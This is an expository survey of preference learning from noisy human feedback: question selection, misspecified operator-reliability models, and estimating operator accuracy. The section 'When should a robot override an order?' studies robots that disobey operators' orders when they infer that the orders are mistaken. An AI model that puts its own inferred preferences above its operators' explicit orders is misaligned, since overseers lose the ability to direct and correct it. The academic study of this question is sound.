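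Information gain can also perform badly when there are many features. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, simulated 30 users of assistive devices such as exoskeletons. The learner had to reach a 10% error rate when predicting which of two outcomes a user would prefer, including in many close pairs. This took 958 comparisons with random questions, 563 with information gain, and 413 with Park and Collins's own rule, which chooses trials that should reduce uncertainty across the whole region where the user's preference is in doubt.

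With the largest number of outcome features that Park and Collins tested, information gain needed more questions than random selection. They suspect that it keeps selecting questions about remote regions where there is little data and the candidate rewards disagree only because they extrapolate differently. More noise increased the number of questions needed under every rule, but also the relative advantage of choosing questions well.

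### The factory route planner

The planner that Wilde, Kulić and Smith described in 2019 selects questions differently. An operator draws traffic rules on a factory map, such as one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid. Each rule has a hidden weight in seconds, the delay the operator would accept to avoid breaking it once. The map is a network of short segments, and the planner scores a route by adding its travel time to the weights of all the rules it breaks, counted once per segment. A one-way road has two weights, a reward for following it and a penalty for driving the wrong way.

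The robot begins with a route that obeys every rule as far as possible. Each question compares the current route with one alternative. If the operator prefers the alternative, it becomes the current route. The robot can keep working while it waits for an answer, and the operator can answer when it suits them.

Wilde and colleagues call a set of weights that share the same best route an equivalence region. Suppose the factory also has a middle route that takes 72 seconds and includes 6 metres among pedestrians. The short route is best if the penalty is below 0.86 seconds per metre, the middle route between 0.86 and 3, and the long route above 3. The planner only needs to find the right one of these three regions, not the exact penalty.

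An answer has likelihood p in a region where all the weights favour the chosen route, 1 − p where they all favour the rejected route, and 1/2 in a mixed region.

The short and long routes are equally good at 1.5 seconds per metre, which lies inside the middle region. With p = 0.9, the answer "long" has a likelihood of 0.1 in the short region, 0.5 in the middle region and 0.9 in the long region. If each region started with a probability of one third, this answer changes the probabilities to 7%, 33% and 60%.

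The value of one half is a simplification. About 70% of the middle region lies above 1.5, so if all its penalties were equally likely, the true likelihood of "long" would be 0.66. Using one half loses this information, but it keeps the list of regions short enough for the planner to update quickly.

Even this list can take too long to compute. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of rules, and Wilde and colleagues prove that counting them belongs to a class of problems with no known fast method. In practice, the planner samples many sets of weights, finds the best route for each, and works with the regions it has found.

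### How the planner picks a question

The planner stores an unscaled score for every region and greedily picks the alternative route expected to reduce the total of these scores most, considering only the next answer. This differs from volume removal only in that each region counts by its score, regardless of how many weights it contains. A huge region in which every weight leads to the same route therefore can't dominate the choice.

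The formula is still 1 − P(A)² − P(B)², so the rule still scores a question higher when its answer is less predictable, whatever the reason. In the three-route example, the current route is the long one, and the planner can compare it with either of the others.

| Alternative to the long route | Planner's score | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.50 | 0.35 bits |
| Middle | 0.46 | 0.48 bits |

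The planner would pick the short route, although comparing the long route with the middle one would be more informative. The mixed region makes the first comparison look better than it is. But unlike volume removal, the planner can't choose a worthless question, because each route on the screen is the best in its own region, so at least two regions always disagree about the answer.

In a later paper, the researchers mention a related drawback. On some maps, every available question leaves most regions mixed, and the planner learns slowly.

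### Why it converges

Wilde and colleagues prove that the planner eventually finds the operator's best route if its list of regions is complete. The argument begins with a single pair of routes, one of which is truly better. If the operator's true accuracy, p, is above one half, correct answers will outnumber wrong ones in the long run. The probability that they don't after n answers is at most exp(−2n × (p − 1/2)²), by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. For p = 0.7, this upper bound is 1.8% after 50 answers and 0.03% after 100.

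Under the net-count formula, the robot's odds in favour of A are p/(1 − p) raised to the power of A's lead, where p is the *assumed* accuracy. The lead itself depends on the operator's true accuracy. Even if the assumed accuracy is wrong, the odds grow without limit as the lead grows, as long as p is above one half. For example, an operator with a true accuracy of 0.7 gives A an average lead of 40 after 100 answers. At that lead, the odds are about 11 million to 1 even if the robot assumes an accuracy of only 0.6.

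With more than two routes, the planner has to rule out every wrong region. For each one, it must keep getting answers to questions that compare the true best route with another route and count fully against that region. One comparison can count fully against several regions, so the operator doesn't have to compare every pair of routes.

The greedy rule keeps asking such questions. With an assumed accuracy of 0.9, each answer multiplies the score of a region it contradicts by 0.1 and the score of a mixed region by 0.5. A neglected region's score therefore grows fivefold relative to the score of each region that the answer contradicts. Because there are finitely many regions, the neglected region's score must eventually become large enough for the planner to ask about it.

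The proof does not show how many questions this takes. It also assumes that the operator answers correctly more than half the time on every pair of routes, and that errors average out over repeated questions. An operator who misreads one road on the map and always gives the same wrong answer about it would violate these assumptions, even if their other answers were accurate.

### What the simulations found

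People drew the traffic rules for the factory tests, but Wilde and colleagues simulated every answer. They counted a trial as converged if the planner assigned the true weights a probability above one half within 30 questions.

The first experiment had 180 trials with noisily rational operators who were right about 90% of the time. The region-based rule converged in 70% of trials and volume removal in 40%. Under the region-based rule, the median belief passed 0.5 at question 17 and 0.9 after question 21, while under volume removal it never passed 0.2. In most trials, the final belief was near certainty or near zero, because the belief rose quickly once the true best route had appeared on the screen.

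In this test, volume removal often chose questions that eliminated a large volume of weights but hardly changed the belief about which route was best. The flaw involving identical routes can't explain the gap, because volume removal also had to compare the current route with one from a list, so it couldn't offer two copies of the same route.

In the second experiment, operators had a fixed accuracy, and lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 roughly halved the convergence rate under both rules. Under volume removal, the rate dropped from just under 45% of trials to 20%. Such a drop is unsurprising because thirty answers can supply at most 15.9 bits at p = 0.9 and 8.3 bits at p = 0.8. With 8.3 bits, a robot can single out one of about 320 equally likely regions.

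In the third experiment, the operator's true accuracy was 0.7 or 0.85, and the planner assumed either the correct value or one that was 0.1 too high or too low. Errors in the assumed value made very little difference over 20 questions, but the true accuracy mattered a lot. At 0.7, the planner made almost no progress on the map with 52 constraints. Twenty answers at that accuracy carry at most 2.4 bits of information, so no rule for choosing questions could have done much better on a map with many plausible routes.

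The effect is small partly because a wrong p scales all the evidence roughly equally. If no regions are mixed, the region that is consistent with the most answers ranks first at any assumed accuracy above one half, and only the robot's confidence in it changes. With 20 trials for each combination of settings, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

The last test ran the planner on an outdoor map of the University of Waterloo's campus with 50 randomly generated rules. The median belief passed 0.5 after 15 questions and 0.9 after 40. The planner therefore works on a different kind of map, but 40 questions are a lot to ask anyone for a single trip.

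### Asking about the costliest mistake

A year later, the same researchers proposed another selection rule in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020). They argue that a robot should focus less on reducing uncertainty about the weights than on avoiding bad routes. Regret is the cost of the route the robot would take, divided by the cost of the best route, both measured under the operator's true weights. For each pair of candidate weights it considers, the robot adds together the regrets of mistaking each candidate for the other, then multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both candidates. It then shows the operator the best route for each candidate in the highest-scoring pair.

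Suppose the robot considers penalties of 0.5, 2 and 4 seconds per metre equally likely for the three factory routes. If the true penalty is 4, the short route totals 140 seconds and the best route 90, a regret of 1.56. If it is 0.5, the long route totals 90 seconds and the best route 70, a regret of 1.29. These regrets add up to 2.84 before rounding, more than for any other pair of routes, so the robot asks the operator to compare the short route with the long one. The combined regret for confusing the middle and long routes is only 2.14, because neither mistake would matter much to the operator.

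The rule worked well even though the robot assumed a fixed accuracy of 0.85 and the simulated operators were instead noisily rational. In a driving task with four features, it did about as well as information gain after ten questions. On a map with 18 marked areas, it found the best route within five questions in nearly all trials, while the routes learned through information gain were still about 15% worse than the best on average after eight.

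Routes with high regret differ a lot in cost, so they are usually easy to compare. In the driving task, the simulated operators averaged 94% accuracy on the regret questions and 84% on the information-gain questions. Choosing questions by regret therefore compensates for a weakness of the fixed-accuracy model, which assumes the same accuracy on easy and hard questions. Wilde and colleagues left testing with people for later work.

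### The 2020 study with people

The 2020 factory study didn't test the accuracy parameter, because it used an older learner that assumed error-free answers. People's answers cut travel times by 14% within 20 questions. Before the questions, following a participant's rules made trips take 1.81 times as long as they would have without any rules. Afterwards they took 1.55 times as long, and this ratio varied less between participants. The 21 newcomers gained more than the 10 people who had used the system before.

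Participants chose the alternative route in 44% of the questions. They accepted at least one alternative for 62% of the delivery tasks they saw, which suggests that many hadn't realised how much their rules would slow the robot down. Almost half of the participants wanted to change the rules themselves while answering.

The learner worked out one alternative route for each of several delivery tasks, then asked about the task where the alternative would save the most time. The routes it compared were therefore usually very different at first and became more similar in later questions. If people err most on close comparisons, as noisy rationality predicts, the later answers were the least reliable, but the learner still treated them as certain. Wilde and colleagues recommend a probabilistic model of the operator for future work.

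## What happens when the assumed reliability is wrong?

An operator whose true accuracy is 0.7 answers the same question ten times and picks route A seven times. A leads by four answers, so the net-count formula gives odds of (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, and the robot should assign A a probability of 0.97. From the same answers, a robot that assumes p = 0.9 would assign A a probability of 0.9998, and one that assumes p = 0.6 would assign it 0.84.

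All three robots favour A because they started at even odds. If a robot starts with a strong belief in B, the assumed accuracy can also change which route it favours.

| Assumed accuracy | P(A), starting at even odds | P(A), starting at 10 to 1 against A | P(A), starting at 100 to 1 against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 (correct) | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.9998 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

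If the robot's starting odds are 10 to 1 against A, the ten answers should make it switch from B to A, but it stays with B if it assumes a reliability of 0.6. If the starting odds are 100 to 1 against A, the same answers are not enough to justify switching, but a robot that assumes a reliability of 0.9 switches anyway.

The robot's confidence can matter even when its favoured route stays the same. Suppose route A saves a minute if the robot is right about the operator's preference and adds an hour if it is wrong. Taking A is worthwhile only at odds better than 60 to 1. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes the correct feedback accuracy would reach 30 to 1 and not take A, while one that assumes 0.9 would reach 6,561 to 1 and take it.

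In a noisy-rationality model, a wrong β can also distort the robot's estimate of how strong the operator's preferences are. Suppose an operator counts each metre among pedestrians as 2 seconds of delay and has a β of 0.1 per second. This operator picks the long factory route 73% of the time. From the same choices, a robot that assumes β = 0.2 would infer a penalty of 1.75 seconds per metre, and one that assumes β = 1 would infer 1.55. The estimate moves towards the break-even point of 1.5 because a very precise operator would waver only if the two routes seemed almost equally good. A robot that assumes β = 0.05 would overestimate the penalty at 2.5. Repeating the question would make the robot more confident in the wrong penalty without correcting it.

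### Fitted β against a default of 1

Many designers leave β at 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) tests the consequences with a simulated robot on a 10 by 10 grid of tiles in four colours. The operator valued each colour differently, and the robot had to infer the four values from five inputs of a single type, either demonstrations, comparisons, or commands to stop at a chosen point on a planned path.

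The experiment compared three robots. One assumed β = 1, one first estimated β from 20 practice inputs given for rewards it already knew, and one knew the true β. The score was regret, which is 0 if the robot behaves as well as it would with the true reward and 1 if it does no better than moving at random.

When the simulated operator was much noisier than β = 1 implies, the default robot, which assumed β = 1, had clearly higher regret than the robot with a fitted β and the robot given the true value. When the operator was more precise than β = 1 implies, the default robot did about as well as the other two. Throughout, the robot with the fitted β nearly matched the one given the true value. The four colour values could not shrink to make up for an overestimated β, because their squares always summed to 1.

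Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain why overestimating β did more harm:

- **A perfect operator.** If the operator always picks the best option, the true reward is among those that make the choice most probable, whatever β the robot assumes.
- **Confidence.** With β = 0 and no initial preference among rewards, the robot's belief stays spread evenly. As β grows very large, the belief collapses onto the rewards under which the operator's choice was the best one.
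- **Mistakes.** If the operator picks an option that is worse than the best by some amount, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β × that amount).

Overestimating an operator's reliability matters most when the operator makes a mistake. Suppose the long route is 10 seconds better and the operator picks the short one. Under the true reward, this answer has a likelihood of 0.27 if the robot assumes a reliability of β = 0.1, but only 0.00005 if it assumes β = 1. In the second case, the robot needs many more correct answers to recover.

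The proof of the claim about perfect operators has a gap. It shows that the operator's choice is the best option under the true reward, but does not compare the true reward with other possible rewards. Suppose the true penalty is 2 seconds per metre and a perfect operator picks the long route. At β = 0.1, that answer has a likelihood of 0.73 under the true penalty and 0.99 under a penalty of 4, so the wrong penalty explains it better. A low β weakens this bias towards extreme rewards but does not remove it. The claim that underestimating β does little harm is therefore better supported by the simulations than by this proposition.

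### Operators with systematic biases

The researchers also simulated operators whose errors did not follow the Boltzmann model. Some gave too little weight to later rewards, some judged a path mainly by its most intense moment, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about where a move would lead. The benchmark was a robot with an exact model of the operator's bias.

Fitting β to demonstrations reduced regret for short-sighted operators and for those who focused on intense moments. When an operator had both biases, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the exact model. The fitted β was lower than the default, so the robot treated the biased behaviour as noise and relied on it less. Ghosal and colleagues confirmed this by changing the default β for short-sighted operators. Lowering it to 0.5 brought the robot's performance closer to that of robots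 using the fitted β or the exact model, and raising it to 5 made performance worse.

Fitting β didn't help with optimism, and it gave only a slight, non-significant improvement for stop commands from short-sighted operators. No value of β can help if every candidate reward explains the biased behaviour about equally well. This happened with extremely short-sighted operators, even though the Boltzmann model fitted their behaviour closely and the fitted β hardly changed between rewards. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that the robot has learned the right reward.

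A bias may also affect one kind of input but not another. An optimist who steers a robot may take a risky path because they believe the robot won't slip. When the same person compares two finished paths, any slips have already happened, so their optimism no longer matters. A robot that modelled the bias could ask for comparisons instead.

*Human irrationality* (2021) had already found that a wrong model can do more damage than the bias itself. In its simulations, assuming a Boltzmann operator with β = 10 impaired learning far more than the biases did when the robot knew about them. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. The robot assumes they saw both and concludes that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much.

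### The most informative kind of input

Robots that can choose between kinds of input also use β to decide which kind to request. Larian and colleagues assumed perfect inputs and found that demonstrations narrow down the weights fastest at first. Ghosal and colleagues found that the most informative kind of input depends on β, even when the operator is equally precise in every kind. Demonstrations were the most informative at high β, and comparisons were at low β.

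A demonstrator can choose from a huge number of movements, and most of them reveal little about the reward. A demonstrator with a low β often produces one of these by accident. In a comparison, the robot picks both options, so it can leave out uninformative movements and offer the operator two that differ in a useful way. But the robot may ask about a feature the operator doesn't care about, which becomes more likely as the number of features grows.

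To test the two uses of β separately, the researchers gave some robots the correct values only for choosing questions and others only for interpreting answers. In one test, the simulated operator had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stop commands and 10 for comparisons. Correct values mattered more for choosing questions, because a robot that assumed β = 1 for everything underestimated how reliable the comparisons were.

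In another test, the robot assumed β = 10, while the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stop commands. Here, correct values mattered most for interpreting answers. The robot usually still asked for demonstrations, which was the right choice, but then trusted them too much.

### The study with seven people

The researchers then repeated the experiment with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which the screen displayed as a list of points per colour. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations difficult: the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction unless the person pressed another key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour.

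For each of the five reward functions, the robot estimated β from the person's inputs for the other four, then inferred the one left out. This gave 35 trials.

| Inputs the robot learned from | p-value, fitted β against β = 1 |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | 0.34 |
| Whichever of the two the robot chose | 0.0001 |

Fitting the reliability parameter β improved learning from demonstrations and helped most when the robot chose between demonstrations and comparisons. It made no clear difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The default β of 1 was probably too low for comparisons, so this result is consistent with the simulations in which underestimating β did little harm.

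The 35 trials came from only seven people, and trials from the same person tend to be similar, so the p-values may overstate the evidence. The participants also followed rewards the researchers had assigned. People expressing their own wishes might be less consistent or care about something other than tile colours. Since then, researchers have adapted β to the person as well as to the kind of input, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* adjusts it for each answer.

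### Is it safer to underestimate?

Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't estimate β accurately to choose a value that is too low rather than too high. A newer experiment in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this advice. They simulated demonstrators with four values of β, from nearly random to nearly perfect, and tested their algorithm on each demonstrator with each of the four values as the assumed β. They then compared the probability the algorithm gave to the best action with the probability the demonstrator gave it. Slight underestimation generally did less harm than overestimation. With few demonstrations, the algorithm did best when the assumed β was lower than the true one, but this pattern changed with the number of demonstrations.

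The fixed-accuracy model illustrates the drawback of this caution. Suppose an operator's true accuracy is 0.7, and the robot starts from even odds and repeats a question until it assigns one answer a probability of at least 99%.

| Assumed accuracy | Lead at which the robot stops | Average number of answers | Chance of settling on the wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 | 30 | 0.004% |
| 0.7 (correct) | 6 | 15 | 0.6% |
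| 0.9 | 3 | 6 | 7% |

The robot that assumes 0.9 asks its operator for about nine fewer answers per question than it would with the correct accuracy, but makes roughly twelve times as many mistakes. The robot that assumes 0.6 is almost never wrong, but it asks for twice as many answers as necessary. For a drone operator during a search, the extra questions could be a worse problem than the mistakes. If the robot instead stops when the next answer seems too uninformative to be worth asking for, underestimating the operator's accuracy can make it stop too early.

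Underestimating the operator's reliability also gives the designer's prior more influence. If the prior is 10 to 1 against the operator's true preference, correct answers must outnumber incorrect ones by three to overturn it when the robot assumes p = 0.7, but by six when it assumes p = 0.6. An operator whose true accuracy is 0.7 takes about 8 answers on average to reach a lead of three and about 15 to reach a lead of six, so a robot that underestimates reliability acts on the wrong prior for longer.

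In Ghosal and colleagues' own simulations, underestimating β also made the inferred colour values less accurate, although the robot behaved about as well on the grid. The robot might do worse on another task with those values. The test with precise comparisons also showed that a robot that underestimates the reliability of one kind of input may not ask for it often enough.

Assuming that feedback is less reliable than it may be is sensible when the robot has few inputs, a mistake would be serious, and the prior is weak. This is harder to justify when the operator has little time or the designer had to guess the prior.

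### Why some studies find wrong values harmless

In the 2019 factory simulations by Wilde and colleagues, an error of 0.1 in the assumed accuracy hardly mattered, whereas Yamagata and colleagues found severe harm when they assumed an accuracy of 0.8 for simulated trainers who were sometimes as low as 0.2. The fixed-accuracy model predicts both results. If an operator with true accuracy p answers a question, the log-odds move towards the truth by an average of:

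(2p − 1) × ln(assumed p / (1 − assumed p))

| True accuracy | Assumed accuracy | Average shift towards the truth per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | −0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.83 |

When the true and assumed accuracies are both above one half, feedback on average shifts the robot's belief toward the person's true preference. A wrong assumed value therefore affects how quickly the robot learns and how confident it becomes, but not which preference it settles on. In the factory simulations, every true and assumed accuracy was at least 0.6.

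If the operator's true accuracy is below one half but the robot assumes a value above it, the robot will on average read each answer as evidence for the wrong option, and more answers will make it more certain of the mistake. After 20 answers from an operator with accuracy 0.2, a robot that assumes 0.8 would typically favour the wrong option by about 17 million to 1.

The size of the error in the assumed reliability doesn't predict the harm well. If a robot assumes an accuracy of 0.8 for two operators whose true accuracies are 0.55 and 0.45, it will eventually become certain of the right answer with the first and of the wrong answer with the second. An operator's accuracy falls below one half on every question if they think that clicking on a route rejects it, and on a few questions if they misread part of the map.

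In the Boltzmann model, a robot that assumes a positive β when the true β is negative treats evidence for a reward as evidence against it. The same reversal can happen when β is correct but the robot is wrong about which options the operator had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the most extreme case, the operator's choice has the lowest true reward of all the options the robot thinks were available, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite reward.

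Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with unlimited data, a robot using the Boltzmann model with the wrong positive β still correctly ranks all possible ways of behaving. This is because the wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. With any other kind of error, the model does not guarantee a correct full ranking.

If the robot only has to find the best behaviour, it can use the Boltzmann model for any operator who, in each situation, has some chance of taking every action but takes the best one more often than any other. Taking the best action most often is the many-option equivalent of an accuracy above one half. A model that assumes perfect operators tolerates no operator error.

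Ghosal and colleagues found more harm because their experiments did not meet the conditions of the proof. Their robot had only five inputs rather than unlimited data, and it could not rescale the reward to compensate for a wrong β. With short-sighted operators, the model also had the wrong value for a different parameter, which sets how much people value later rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that a wide class of models is not robust to any error in that parameter. This may be why fitting β only partly corrected for short-sightedness.

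A wrong β also does less damage if the robot uses it only to select questions. The robot may ask a poor question, but the error doesn't affect how it interprets the answer. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) added random amounts of up to 1, 2 or 3 to each simulated teacher's β when choosing questions and teachers, and performance remained stable.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) covers errors in the model of the operator more generally. It proves that small biases in the operator, if chosen maliciously, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But under assumptions that Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

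### When should a robot override an order?

A robot that treats an order as noisy evidence may decide that the operator did not mean it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies when this helps. Its example is a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child accidentally switch it to manual driving.

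In the model, the operator orders an action at each step. The robot re-estimates the reward weights from all the orders so far, including the new one, then takes the action that is best under that estimate. It obeys only when that is the action the operator ordered.

If the robot's model is correct and it uses its full belief about the weights, it earns at least as much reward on average as a robot that always obeys. The best robot obeys every order only if the operator never makes mistakes. The robot can do better than one that always obeys only by sometimes disobeying, and once it has learned the weights, it follows only the orders that are right. An operator who makes more mistakes leaves more room for improvement, but the robot takes longer to learn from their orders.

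Suppose the factory robot is unsure whether its operator has the low-penalty or the high-penalty weights, and the operator orders the short route. The short route is 20 seconds better under the low penalty and 10 seconds worse under the high one. The robot should therefore override the order if the odds on the high penalty are still above 2 to 1 after it counts the order as evidence.

| Assumed accuracy | Odds on the high penalty, with a 20-to-1 prior and no earlier orders | Odds on the high penalty, with an even prior and three earlier orders for the long route |
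|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 16 (override) | 1.5 (obey) |
| 0.7 | 8.6 (override) | 5.4 (override) |
| 0.95 | 1.1 (obey) | 361 (override) |

Underestimating the operator's accuracy can make a robot more or less obedient, depending on where the robot's belief comes from, so it is not a reliable way to get either result. The robot becomes less obedient if its belief comes from its designer, because a single order can't outweigh the prior. It becomes more obedient if its belief comes from the operator's earlier orders, because it discounts those orders too.

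For noisy rationality, Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that ignores priors and picks the weights that make the orders most probable takes the same actions whatever β it assumes, because doubling β only halves the estimated weights. (Their β measures noise, so it is 1/β here.) A robot that combines the orders with a prior, which is the best approach when the model is right, can change its actions when β is wrong. The robot that ignores priors is also at least as obedient to the operator's first order as any other robot that acts on estimated weights. The researchers see both properties as reasons to prefer it when the model is in doubt.

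Missing features are a bigger problem. Suppose the floor on the usual route is wet, so the operator orders a detour that takes longer and passes just as many pedestrians. The robot's model includes only time and pedestrians, and no plausible weights on them would make the detour the best choice. The robot will therefore refuse the order, however accurate it assumes the operator to be.

In simulations with ten possible actions, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually gained the full advantage over the always-obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

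A robot can also test for missing features while it obeys its first ten orders. For each order, it checks whether the weights it would infer from that order alone make the ordered action the best one. If no features are missing, this should nearly always be true. If it often isn't, the robot keeps obeying instead of acting on its own estimates. In the simulations, robots with this test did better than those without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The test detects only orders that the robot's features cannot explain at all, so a robot could still override an operator whose unusual reasons look like ordinary preferences.

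All these results come from mathematics and simulated operators. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites the 2017 paper and presents a benchmark for ethical disobedience in robots.

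## Can a robot estimate how reliable its operator is?

Suppose a robot asks its operator ten questions on which the high-penalty and low-penalty weights disagree, and nine of the ten answers favour the high penalty. An operator with high-penalty weights and an accuracy of 0.9 is as likely to produce this record as one with low-penalty weights and an accuracy of 0.1. More answers don't help, because every possible record is equally likely under both explanations. If the robot starts at even odds on the weights and treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its odds stay even however many questions it asks.

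Noisy rationality has the same problem. Reversing the sign of β and of every reward weight leaves all the likelihoods unchanged, just as doubling β and halving the weights does. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved more generally that behaviour alone doesn't uniquely determine what a person wants and how they pursue it. Favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because it can't separate the true explanation from others that would lead the robot to act badly. The designer therefore has to add an assumption about people that can't be learned by observing them.

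The simplest assumption is that p is above one half. If the robot in the example treats every value of p between 0.5 and 1 as equally likely, the ten answers give odds of 170 to 1 in favour of the high penalty. If p were known to be 0.9, the odds would be 43 million to 1. But the assumption is wrong for an operator who thinks that clicking on a route rejects it, so it is worth checking against other evidence, such as questions with known answers, the robot's own experience or other people's answers.

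### Questions with known answers

In calibration, the operator answers test questions for which the robot already has the right answers. The robot usually turns the score into a belief about p, the operator's accuracy, using a Beta distribution, which is a curve over the values from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, a and b, and its average is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every accuracy is equally likely. Each right answer adds 1 to a, and each wrong answer adds 1 to b.

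Nine right answers and one wrong one turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(10, 2), with an average of 0.83. One more right answer would raise the average to 0.85, and one more wrong answer would lower it to 0.77.

| Test score | Average estimate of p | 90% range for p | Factor on the odds for the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.64 to 0.97 | 5 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.995 | 11 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.86 | 0.73 to 0.96 | 6.3 |
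| 90 of 100 | 0.89 | 0.84 to 0.94 | 8.3 |

Ten test questions leave p very uncertain. An answer should get about six times as much weight if p is at the top of the first range as it should if p is at the bottom. The Beta distribution at least keeps the robot from overreacting to a short test, because a perfect score gives a factor of 11, whereas setting p = 1 would make the factor infinite.

Because p is uncertain, an operator's answers are also partly redundant. After a score of 9 out of 10 on the test, one new answer multiplies the odds by 5, and two that agree multiply them by 18. If the operator's accuracy were known to be 0.83, two would multiply them by 25. The multiplier is smaller when p is uncertain because the operator may be less reliable than the test suggested, which would make both answers weaker evidence.

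The robot rarely knows the correct answers to questions about the operator's own preferences. If it can safely assume that everyone prefers a shorter trip, it can test the operator with two routes that differ only in travel time. Such questions are easy, so they mostly detect slips and reversed answers, and the results overstate how well the operator will do on close calls. The studies that fit β to known rewards instead have people answer according to a reward function they are given, but this measures how well they apply someone else's preferences.

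Passing a test also doesn't guarantee that an operator will stay accurate. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) found nine people who passed attention checks while labelling small photographs for an image dataset, but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

### Asking the same question again

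Repetition needs no known answers. If the operator answers a question twice and the errors are independent, the two answers agree when both are right, with probability p², or both are wrong, with probability (1 − p)²:

agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 0.9 this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%. Solving the formula for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement rate − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 82% between repeated answers implies that the operator's accuracy, p, is either 0.9 or 0.1, so estimating p from repeated questions requires assuming that it is above one half. If the operator answers 50 questions twice and gives the same answer both times on 41 of them, the 90% range for p is about 0.84 to 0.95. The method works poorly for weak operators, because an accuracy of 0.6 produces 52% agreement and guessing produces 50%.

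The formula also overestimates accuracy when some questions are much harder than others. An operator who is always right on half of the questions and guesses on the rest has an average accuracy of 0.75. The answers agree 75% of the time, so the formula gives an accuracy of 0.85.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They answered 60 comparisons per session, and six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make them harder to recognise. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. If errors were independent and preferences fixed, accuracy would be roughly 0.94 on the most stable comparison and 0.80 on the least stable. People were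 most consistent when nearly all the features favoured one patient, as noisy rationality predicts.

Some of these changes were probably not errors. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants came to rely on fewer features. The repetition formula counts a change of mind as a mistake, so a robot that waits two weeks before repeating a question may underestimate its operator's reliability. If it repeats the question after two minutes, it may overestimate reliability because the operator may remember the first answer.

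The method fails when an operator makes the same mistake consistently. An operator who misreads the map in the same way every time has an agreement rate of 100%, so the robot estimates p as 1. Kazemi (2018), in *Comparison Based Learning from Weak Oracles*, calls it unrealistic to assume that errors are independent when the same question is repeated, and proposes letting people answer only when they are quite sure.

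### Estimating accuracy and preference together

Yamagata and colleagues estimate the right answers and the operator's accuracy in turn, using a standard statistical method called expectation–maximisation. Like Advise, their program receives verdicts of "right" and "wrong" on its actions. It starts by assuming that each operator's accuracy is 0.5. It then repeatedly uses its estimate of accuracy to infer the right answers, and uses those answers to estimate how often the operator is mistaken.

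Let h⁺ be the number of "right" verdicts a trainer has given on an action and h⁻ the number of "wrong" ones. The program first calculates P₁, the probability that the action is the best one, from the verdicts, the current estimate of p and its own experience of the game. P₀ is 1 − P₁. It then updates the estimate:

new p = (P₁ × h⁺ + P₀ × h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻)

The numerator is the expected number of correct verdicts, where "right" is correct if the action is best and "wrong" is correct if it isn't. The program repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing.

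In a simplified case with two aisles and a single trainer accuracy p, the robot's own experience gives aisle A a 70% chance of being the better one. The trainer has said "right" eight times and "wrong" twice when the robot took it. At p = 0.5 the verdicts don't change P₁, the probability that aisle A is better, so it stays at 0.7 and the new estimate of p is (0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2) / 10 = 0.62. At p = 0.62 the verdicts raise P₁ to 0.98, and the estimate becomes 0.79. It settles at 0.80. If the robot's experience had given aisle A a 30% chance, the same ten verdicts would have taken the estimate to 0.38, then 0.21, then 0.20.

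The robot's experience therefore determines which of the two mirror-image explanations it accepts. Even if aisle A had only a 51% chance, the estimate would still settle at 0.80, although the evidence would favour 0.8 over 0.2 by only 51 to 49. A robot that misjudges an action early on could conclude that a good trainer is giving reversed verdicts.

Yamagata and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the estimates from many situations. They give an estimate more weight if the trainer has given many verdicts in that situation and if the program has learned large values for the actions there, which is a rough sign of experience.

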